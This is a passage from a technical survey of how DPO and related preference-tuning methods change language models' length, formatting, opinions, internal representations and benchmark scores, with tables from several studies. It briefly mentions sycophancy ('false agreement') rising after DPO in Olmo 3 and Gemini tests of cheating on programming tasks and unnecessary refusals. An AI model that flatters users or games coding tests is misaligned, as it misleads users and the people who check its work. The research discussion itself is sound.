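The result may not fully apply to ordinary DPO. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, which changes how length affects the loss. The adapter works at one layer and can use only the directions the autoencoder found, whereas DPO usually changes weights throughout the network. The adapter also reduced the 9B model's GSM8K score from 75.7% to zero, while full SimPO training raised it to 77.8%. Ferrao and colleagues present the adapter as a diagnostic tool. It shows that UltraFeedback contains a strong stylistic signal that a model can exploit, but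 not how heavily DPO relies on that signal.

Fixed steering vectors did not lower the preference loss as well as the adapter, which adjusts its changes to each hidden state. This is some evidence against the idea that preference tuning amounts to a single steering vector.

### When the preferred response is worse on another measure

Preference data can reward a habit that conflicts with another goal, such as brevity or correctness. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) studied "conflict pairs", in which the preferred response does worse on a separate score. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the preferred response was longer in 57% of pairs. Liu and Yan also built pairs from model answers to GSM8K maths problems, preferring the more detailed explanation. In 71% of these pairs, the preferred explanation led to a wrong answer.

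Their "constraint drift" measures neither hidden states nor newly written text. It concerns only the two stored responses in each pair. Let $q$ be the model's probability of the preferred response divided by its total probability for both, and let $c$ be the cost of a response, such as its length. The expected cost is

$$q\,c(y_w)+(1-q)\,c(y_l)$$

and drift is the change in its average since before DPO. For example, suppose the preferred response has 1,500 characters and the rejected one has 1,000. If $q$ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the expected length rises from 1,200 to 1,250 characters. The drift is +50, although the model hasn't written anything.

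Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct several times, each time with a different average weight on the conflict pairs. A weight of 1 is ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 removes the conflict pairs. In the table, "preference" is the average value of $q$, and drift on GSM8K is the change in the probability of the wrong answer.

| Weight on conflict pairs | HelpSteer2 drift (characters) | HelpSteer2 preference | GSM8K drift (points) | GSM8K preference |
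|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 0.454 | – | 0.351 |
| 0 | −46 | 0.489 | −13.8 | 0.358 |
| 0.3 | −30 | 0.532 | +1.6 | 0.423 |
| 0.5 | −15 | 0.550 | +2.9 | 0.434 |
| 0.7 | −5 | 0.560 | +4.1 | 0.443 |
| 1 | +20 | 0.566 | +5.9 | 0.453 |

Drift rose with the weight in all five datasets where conflicts were common. It stayed close to zero in a sixth dataset, which covered safety and had conflicts in only 2.5% of its pairs.

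Removing the conflict pairs made drift negative, but it also removed much of what the model had learned about preferences from DPO. On four datasets, the filtered model kept only 7% to 41% of ordinary DPO's gain in preference. On a fifth, a set of Reddit post summaries, it favoured the preferred responses less than it had before training.

For correctness, though, these figures overstate the harm from filtering. The preference score includes pairs where the preferred answer is wrong, so a model that always favoured the right answer would score badly on 71% of the GSM8K pairs. The harm is more serious for length, because annotators may have had good reasons to prefer a longer response.

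Liu and Yan also derive a way to predict the direction of drift before training. They add up the cost differences in pairs where the preferred response has the lower cost, then divide by the same sum for pairs where it has the higher cost. If the ratio is below 1, they predict that the cost will rise. For GSM8K, the ratio is roughly 29 to 71, or 0.4. The prediction was right on all six datasets, which supports the idea that the two kinds of pair pull the model in opposite directions.

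Their correction, CoDPO, uses this ratio to weight conflict pairs and makes further adjustments during training. On HelpSteer2 it reduced drift from 59 characters to 19. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because ordinary DPO drifted by only 20 characters on the same dataset in another of the paper's experiments. An AI judge compared the two models' responses and rated 75.5% of the comparisons as ties, so a clear shift in the probabilities of stored responses may make little difference to the judged quality of new ones.

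### Penalising length

The first corrections to DPO targeted length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but the trained model's responses were about twice as long, so DPO evidently did much more than copy the length of the preferred responses.

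Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. In the DPO loss, this becomes an offset to the scaled margin:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.005 and the two responses differ by 200 tokens, so the offset is 1 in size. At the start of training, a pair with a longer preferred response then gets a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and a pair with a shorter one gets 0.73. The model still learns from both, but mostly from cases where annotators chose the shorter response.

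Penalising length brought response lengths much closer to those of the SFT model. Raising $\beta$ also shortens responses, by keeping the model closer to its reference. But with GPT-4 as judge, the penalised models won nearly 20% more comparisons on dialogue and 15% more on summaries than models whose responses were shortened to about the same length by raising $\beta$. At least some of the extra length was therefore not needed for the improvement in quality.

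Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argued that the loss itself favours length, even without a bias in the data. Because log-ratios are sums over tokens, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 3 for a 300-token response and 2 for a 200-token one, although neither has improved more per token. Their method, SamPO, randomly selects the same number of tokens from both responses before calculating the margin. They report that it greatly reduces overlong answers. (*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports responses 10% to 40% shorter with another correction.)

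Their argument is incomplete, because a larger margin reduces a pair's weight in the gradient. Any extra push towards longer responses must come from the larger number of tokens that contribute to the gradient. SamPO also failed to shorten responses when Ferrara and colleagues tried it on MultiPref. The smaller model's responses were longer than with ordinary DPO, at 421 tokens, and the larger model's stayed about the same. Equalising the number of tokens can't remove the annotators' preference for longer responses, which may be why it didn't help.

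A strong length penalty can cause a different problem. When Ferrara and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.02, the smaller model's responses shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their length before DPO, and an AI judge rated them below the responses of the model before DPO. This happened because the penalty overcorrected for the annotators' preference for longer responses, which was less than 3 to 1. At this $\alpha$, a difference of 200 tokens gives an offset of 4, so a pair with a shorter preferred response initially has about 55 times the weight of one with a longer preferred response.

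The markdown rate in these short responses rose to 0.70, compared with 0.62 after ordinary DPO. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the training pressure that had lengthened responses now increased markdown instead. This is plausible, since a model penalised for length may rely more on other features that annotators like. But the result comes from a single run of a model that had already deteriorated, and the adjustment for length gives extra weight to the few responses that were still about as long as before. With the milder penalty of 0.005, markdown did not clearly increase.

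### Estimating the bias during training

Ferrara and colleagues' own method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), also adds an offset to the scaled margin, but learns its size from the data. The researchers first name a feature, such as markdown. Let $\delta$ be 1 for a response that has the feature and 0 for one that doesn't. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m+\theta(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the annotators' estimated bias towards the feature. Training adjusts $\theta$ together with the model and discards it afterwards. The method can also learn a separate bias for each annotator, but this made little difference to the trained models.

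If annotators preferred the longer response in 73 of 100 pairs, an offset with $\theta=0.99$ gives each of those 73 pairs a starting weight of about 0.27 and each of the other 27 a starting weight of about 0.73. Each group has a total weight of about 20, so the push towards length cancels. The model can still learn from other differences between the responses.

The table compares the corrections on MultiPref. The gap is the model's agreement with annotators on pairs that differ greatly in length minus its agreement on other pairs, in percentage points. A negative gap suggests overcorrection.

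| Training | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| Length penalty (0.005) | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the gap. Some of the remaining increase may come from useful content, and some may come from smaller length differences, because the method treats two responses as equal in length unless one is at least 1.5 times as long as the other.

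On the signatures, where the bias was artificial, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of DPO's shift in the two main models. But the method depends on naming every relevant feature. When the researchers corrected only for gender in one run, the preference for names typical of black people stayed at DPO's level, and only 28% of the gender shift disappeared, compared with 89% when they corrected for both. Many of the favoured names carried both associations, so the uncorrected preference kept most of the gender shift in place.

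The researchers also reversed the habit without annotators. They took the DPO model's own signed answers, changed only the first name, and trained on each pair in both orders with a fixed offset. The probability of a name typical of women fell from 0.96 to 0.50, while average length and the judge's scores stayed about the same. This suggests that the signature habit could be separated from the rest of what DPO had taught the model.

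Length and markdown are harder cases because we can't tell from preference labels alone whether a feature is a bias. If every annotator favours lists, they may share a superficial taste, or lists may make the answers easier to use. Ferrara and colleagues prove that both explanations fit the labels equally well, so someone has to decide which preferences the model should ignore.

### Training on ties

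Another approach adds "ties", pairs of equally good responses that differ in some incidental feature, and randomly labels one response in each pair as preferred. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) develops this method from a simplified version of DPO. In its analysis, the model scores a response by a weighted sum of features, some related to quality and others incidental.

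DPO can give weight to an incidental feature if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with quality, in which case some of the weight that should go to quality ends up on the feature. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because both patterns remain.

But the two effects can cancel. Suppose annotators judge only quality, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the language model can represent quality fully. Quality alone then explains the choices, and with enough data DPO would give no weight to a feature that merely accompanies quality. A stylistic feature gains lasting weight when it helps predict the choices better than the model's own measure of quality can alone.

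Ties remove the benefit of relying on such a feature. If each order is equally likely, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)+\log\sigma(-\beta m)\big]$$

which is lowest, at 0.693, when the margin is zero. At a scaled margin of 2 in either direction, it is 1.127. The model can therefore lower its loss on ties only by becoming indifferent to the feature that distinguishes the responses.

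Moya and colleagues tested this on synthetic hotel recommendations. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and building age only correlated with quality in the training data. When they reversed that correlation in the test data, the DPO model's accuracy fell from 92% to 64%. Adding ties to the training data raised accuracy on the reversed test to 87% and left accuracy on the original kind of data unchanged.

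A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), investigated which ties help most. A tie has no effect if the model already scores the two responses equally, so the method selects the ties with the largest margins under the DPO model. One test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and pairs in which the safe response was always preferred and usually contained more emojis. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had its emojis removed. The researchers then tested the model on pairs where the safe response usually had fewer emojis. Accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones. On a version of the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

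These tests are good evidence that DPO learns incidental features from the pairs, because the added ties change nothing about quality. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels such pairs against the existing bias instead of at random. But ties are easy to make only when the feature is easy to isolate. Removing emojis leaves the advice intact, while shortening an answer may remove some of its claims.

Tie training also requires someone to judge that two responses are equally good. In a discussion of their post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers agreed that ties can't correct errors in the best available judgement of quality. Ties can still make a model rely less on cruder signs of quality that wouldn't mislead a careful judge.

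## Does preference tuning leave opinions and knowledge alone?

The experiments on length, markdown and signatures show that DPO changes how a model writes. Discussions of whether it also changes the model's knowledge and opinions usually start from the superficial alignment hypothesis, whose first evidence came from SFT and RLHF. Only a few later studies track opinions through preference tuning, and even fewer track stored facts.

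### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis and tested one consequence of it, that a small set of examples should be enough if later training mostly teaches format. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model using only SFT on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses in a uniform style. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

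The new model also outperformed a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. But a model can learn something important from a few examples, so we can't conclude from the small number that it learned only a format. The crowd workers also judged overall quality, which depends partly on style.

### Which tokens change?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in token probabilities. They had the tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer's preceding tokens, and ranked every possible next token by the base model's probability. They called a position unshifted if the tuned model's choice ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third,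 and shifted if it ranked lower.

Over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, about 5% to 8% of tokens were shifted, meaning they fell outside the base model's top three. Words such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To" were common among them, while words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model could supply "Chihuahua" by itself once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The differences between the models were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

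The researchers also wrote a fixed prompt with three example answers in the style of an assistant. With this prompt, strong base models matched or surpassed some tuned models on a broad set of instructions. The base models had to write whole answers themselves, so this is better evidence that they already had the necessary knowledge than the token counts are.

The token counts understate the effect of tuning because the base model predicts each token from the text the tuned model has already written. For example, the base model might open with "Sure" where the tuned model opens with "Sorry". Given "Sorry, I can't", the base model may well predict the rest of the refusal correctly. Only one or two tokens out of 50 would then count as shifted, although the base model on its own would have answered the question. Lin and colleagues count refusal words as stylistic tokens, but whether a model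 refuses is a matter of substance.

Ranks also don't show changes in confidence. A token can rank first both before and after training even if its probability rises from 40% to 95%. With ordinary sampling, the base model would have produced a different token more than half the time.

None of the tuned models in these comparisons were trained with DPO. One was trained with SFT and RLHF, and the other two with SFT. The equivalent test for DPO would rank the DPO model's tokens by their probabilities under the SFT model it started from.

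### Changing only the output matrix

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of tuning's effect a model can achieve without changing its hidden states for a given text. They froze every layer of the Llama 2 base models and trained only a correction to the output matrix to match the chat versions' next-token probabilities as closely as possible. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems solved and the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

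| Test | Size | Base model | New output matrix | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new output matrix also eliminated unsafe answers to harmful requests, as full tuning did. The base models' hidden states therefore already contained enough information to tell harmful requests from others. Chen and colleagues call what the output matrix can learn "superficial knowledge". It is superficial in that it needs no change to earlier layers, but it still determines whether a model helps with dangerous requests.

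In one of their examples, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. With the new output matrix, the base model set out the steps properly but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Given the chat model's answer up to that point, the base model's top prediction for the next digit was 8, not 6. That digit determines whether the answer is right, but a count of shifted tokens includes it as one difference among many, most of which concern layout.

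### Style and reasoning improve at different rates

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models on increasing numbers of examples and had GPT-4o classify the remaining mistakes. On mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The two kinds of error are hard to separate statistically, because for Llama-3-8B on mathematics, the total number of mistakes followed formatting errors ($r^2=0.93$) almost as closely as reasoning errors ($r^2=0.98$). The error analysis also covered only four versions of the model.

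They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4% of the time. Preference judgements, which were the main evidence for the hypothesis in 2023, can therefore fail to reflect a threefold difference in accuracy. On the multi-step questions, however, the judge chose the more accurate model 57% of the time and the LIMA copy 20%.

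A model can score higher on factual questions without learning new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. The base model scored 8% on the direct questions. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained no news from after that cutoff, it scored 32%. The gain must have come from better use of what the model had already learned, or from better guesses.

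All of these experiments used SFT. They show that later training can improve more than format, but they can't show what DPO adds.

### How much information does tuning add?

Much of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both with a quantity that researchers can estimate. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they ask for the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it has access to a model's weights $\theta$:

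$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one given a pretrained model. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. No one can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the experiments give upper bounds on it.

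On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to raise the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2%. Without a program, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6%. To reach their best scores on the same test, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed about 600 kilobytes and SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed about 6 gigabytes. With the fully trained versions of these two models, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved scores further. That may be partly because their later training had included data for the same tests.

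Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the target score to answer earlier critics. Their version of the hypothesis is compatible with the continued gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found, because a model may need very little information to become good at a task and much more to reach its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also find that changing only the output matrix is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so the method's failure on mathematics doesn't show that the task needs a lot of new information.

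This definition makes the hypothesis testable, but it also means the hypothesis no longer distinguishes style from substance. Instructions to support and to oppose immigration are equally short, yet they lead a model that follows them to opposite conclusions. Because pretraining gives a model the arguments for both sides, later training may need very little information to settle which side it takes, so a small update could still change its opinions.

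### Annotators from different countries

A small experiment used DPO to test whether a model picks up annotators' national opinions from their choices in neutral conversations. The researchers took about 600 preference pairs per country from annotators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, leaving out conversations about values or controversial topics. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B for each country, using small added matrices instead of changing all the weights.

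The style comparison used 290 responses to 30 neutral prompts from the US and UK models and measured 22 features. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged 0.1474. Three features differed reliably, all by small amounts. The US model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks. A classifier that tried to identify the model from these features was right 52.67% of the time, with a spread of 9.57 points across five test splits, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

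Much of the measured divergence of 0.1474 could be due to chance. The researchers sorted each feature's values into 50 bins, with about 145 responses per model. If responses were spread evenly over the bins, two samples of that size from the *same* model would typically have a divergence of about 0.1. With 22 features tested at the 95% level, about one would also appear reliable by chance.

For opinions, the researchers compared each model's answer probabilities on international survey questions with the answers people gave in each country. They found no reliable tendency for a model to match its own annotators' country. All four models were closest to US and UK opinion. The US and UK models fit their own countries better than the average of the other three countries, by about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and the Chilean and Mexican models fit theirs worse, but four identical models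 would produce the same pattern. If each scored 0.74 for the US and the UK and 0.71 for Chile and Mexico, the US model would fit its own country 0.02 better than the average of the other three, and the Chilean model would fit its own 0.02 worse.

The result makes it unlikely that a few hundred neutral pairs would strongly pull a model of this size towards national opinion. There could still be a small effect, or a larger one with more pairs, a bigger model or full training of the weights. It is also unclear whether the training taught the models anything specific to each country. This could be tested by checking whether the US model predicts new choices by US annotators better than the UK model does. If it doesn't, the models learned no national preference that could have shifted their opinions.

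Neutral preference pairs can teach a model a trait when someone selects them for it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues that scores preference pairs by how a hidden prompt, such as a description of a character trait, shifts a teacher model's outputs on them. It keeps the highest-scoring pairs and never shows the prompt to the model in training. Models trained with DPO on these pairs showed more of the trait than the starting model or models trained with DPO on randomly chosen pairs. The experiments used the teacher and four unrelated models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Annotators from one country don't select pairs this way, so any signal from their opinions would be much weaker and mixed with their other preferences.

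### When do a model's stances move?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked opinions from the base model through SFT and preference tuning. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and sampled five answers to each from every checkpoint. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They defined drift as the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints. Drift measures the views a model expresses, which may differ from what its hidden states encode.

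The largest early changes came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. The probability came close to its peak in the first 9% of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, became only 1 point more neutral but 15 points more supportive. Each model moved towards the most common stance in its data. On the relevant topics, 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use these datasets to teach general instruction following, so the changes in opinion were unplanned.

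Next came preference tuning with DPO, SimPO or PPO. The table shows the drift on UltraFeedback in percentage points.

| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | DPO | +7 | −13 | +6 |
| Abortion | PPO | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration | DPO | +2 | −12 | +10 |
| Immigration | PPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +18 | −17 | −1 |
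| Climate action | DPO | +1 | −10 | +10 |
| Climate action | PPO | +20 | −18 | −1 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +27 | −24 | −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal to no drift, which seems to understate the change. Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases, so preference tuning made the model more willing to take a side. The 27-point rise under SimPO is larger than the 15-point rise in support for immigration that SFT on Alpaca produced. DPO produced smaller shifts, of at most 13 points, which came close to their peak within the first 28% of training.

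The researchers attribute the limited drift to the data. In UltraFeedback and in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, the preferred and rejected responses mostly take similar positions and differ more in length, tone and wording. To test this, they had a larger model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained one set of models to prefer the supporting responses and another to prefer the opposing ones.

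With this wider gap in values, DPO changed opinions substantially. When the preferred responses supported immigration, the Llama model shifted 53 points towards support. When they opposed it, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, which did not become its dominant stance. (The paper gives 46 points for this condition but labels the figure "support", presumably a slip for "oppose".) SimPO raised support by 15 points, and PPO hardly changed it in either condition.

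Bhatia and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to DPO's reference model, which they say limits how much training can increase a stance that was rare after SFT. The way odds convert to probabilities may be enough to explain the difference. Suppose a model supports immigration in 40% of its answers and opposes it in 5%. If training toward either stance multiplies that stance's odds by 19, support rises to 93% but opposition rises only to 50%. The paper also states that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference, but the DPO loss implies the opposite.

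The contrast between methods is also uncertain. The DPO runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, 20 times that of the PPO and SimPO runs, and this higher rate alone may explain why DPO changed opinions more. The comparison among DPO runs is safer, and there DPO moved stances far more when the two responses in each pair disagreed.

Tests on Google's much larger Gemini models give some support to the idea that SFT is important. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The paper limits its claim to Gemini, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning because the omitted later stages include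 reinforcement learning.

Ordinary preference data can still change some stances substantially. For example, false agreement rose in Olmo 3 after DPO. A dataset may be balanced on immigration but consistently favour responses that agree with the user.

### Facts, truth and refusal inside the model

A model can change the opinion it expresses while retaining the facts behind it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the internals of base models with those of versions that had been through SFT or all later training stages.

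To locate stored facts, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the model's hidden states, one at a time, from its processing of the true statement into its processing of the false one, and measured how far its answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". On all seven datasets, the resulting map of important positions and layers for Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher with the map for Meta's Instruct version. Before comparing the maps, they set the weaker half of the range to zero, so the result mainly shows that the most important locations stayed the same.

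The representations of facts at those locations did change somewhat. Copying hidden states from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. The tuned model could still use the old representations, but it had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

The direction that separates true from false statements changed little between the base and Instruct models. Du and colleagues found this direction by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. On six datasets, a probe built from the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's hidden states with an accuracy within 4 percentage points of the Instruct model's own probe. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's hidden states also changed its true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding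 the Instruct model's own direction.

Some individual beliefs may still have changed, because a model could keep the same direction for truth while changing whether it represents a particular statement as true or false. The statements were also simple and uncontroversial, covering topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, so tuning was unlikely to change the model's answers.

Refusal was different, because the base model's refusal direction had little effect on the Instruct model. Adding the Instruct model's own direction to its hidden states made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Removing its own direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Later training had evidently created a new refusal mechanism or greatly changed the old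 one. The researchers also tested whether changes in confidence came from "entropy neurons", which make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing their order. These neurons were largely the same before and after training, so they don't explain the changes.

These results fit Raina and colleagues' claim that DPO changes behaviour but not belief, but they don't test it, because the study has no separate DPO stage. Its SFT version of Llama comes from Tülu 3 and its Instruct version comes from Meta. Neither was trained from the other, so the difference between them can't be attributed to preference tuning. Tülu 3 also has a public DPO checkpoint, trained directly from that SFT model. Running the same tests on those two checkpoints would show whether DPO moves the direction for truth, and adding disputed statements would show whether it changes where the model places them.

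## Can DPO make answers more or less correct?

DPO often changes a model's scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and factual recall, sometimes by more than ten points. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can raise scores even when the model already writes better responses than the preferred ones, as long as the preferred responses are better than the rejected ones.

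### Learning from the difference between two responses

Geng and colleagues first tested this on the number of bold headings in a response, which is easy to count. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per response. They trained copies of the model on responses with a fixed number of headings.

| Training | Headings in preferred response | Headings in rejected response | Average after training |
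|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the model's number of headings towards three. When DPO trained the model to prefer the same kind of response over one with two headings, the model began turning nearly every word into a heading. The DPO loss rewards the model for favouring more headings over fewer and sets no target number, so training can push the number far above that in either response. Reversing the pairs reduced the number of headings, and pairs with equal numbers hardly changed it, so the difference in headings between the paired responses caused the rise.

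Going beyond the training examples ruins a layout, but it would be useful for correctness. To test this, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to favour its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the preferred responses were no better than what it could already write. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7 and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point rise could be due to chance, although reversing the pairs did move the score the other way.

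### Weak pairs and a stronger model

Geng and colleagues started their main experiment from the 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers had built their preference data from the responses of much larger models and used GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and every rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The table includes MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), PopQA (short factual questions), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as word limits) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

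| Test | 3B Qwen model | Tülu 3 SFT | DPO on weak pairs | DPO on Tülu 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| PopQA | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| MATH | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| IFEval | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
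| Average of 11 tests | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The weak pairs worked as well as the expensive ones, but the 3B Qwen model is weak only on average. It scored twice as high as the Tülu checkpoint on MATH, so some of that gain may come from good examples rather than from the difference between two poor ones. AlpacaEval 2, the AI-judged test, accounts for more than a third of the total improvement, and without it the average gain falls from about 6.2 points to about 4.4.

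GSM8K gives cleaner evidence. In another run, the preferred responses came from the 1.5B Qwen model, which solved 66.2% of the problems, and the rejected ones came from a 0.5B model, which solved 39.2%. The Tülu checkpoint improved from 76.0% to 79.8%, although both models that generated the responses scored lower than it did before training.

The difference in quality between the preferred and rejected responses also has to be large enough. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with GPT-4o rating response quality from 1 to 5. Scores after DPO rose with the gap in ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Training the Tülu checkpoint to prefer a 72B model's responses over those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse. Both responses became less probable in these runs, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing responses much better than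 the model's own.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. There a model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine between that direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$ be this cosine for the student, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the cosines for the teachers that supply the preferred and rejected labels. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student is likely to improve if

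$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0E$$

where $E$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own error. If the student's cosine is 0.8 and the teachers' are 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.072, so the student can improve as long as $E$ is below 0.09. With unrelated errors in 1,000 dimensions, $E$ would typically be only about 0.02 in size. Language models learn from much of the same text, however, so their errors are unlikely to be unrelated.

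### Gains and losses in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 adopted this approach. Ettinger and colleagues give scores for the checkpoints before and after DPO. The table shows the change in points on benchmarks including AIME (a mathematics competition), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of reasoning tasks), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
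|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | −2.0 | +0.3 | +14.5 | +12.2 |
| AIME 2025 | +5.1 | +4.5 | +13.2 | +15.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.4 | +0.3 | +18.3 | +13.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | +7.3 | +6.1 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| GPQA | +2.8 | +1.9 | +7.9 | +6.6 |
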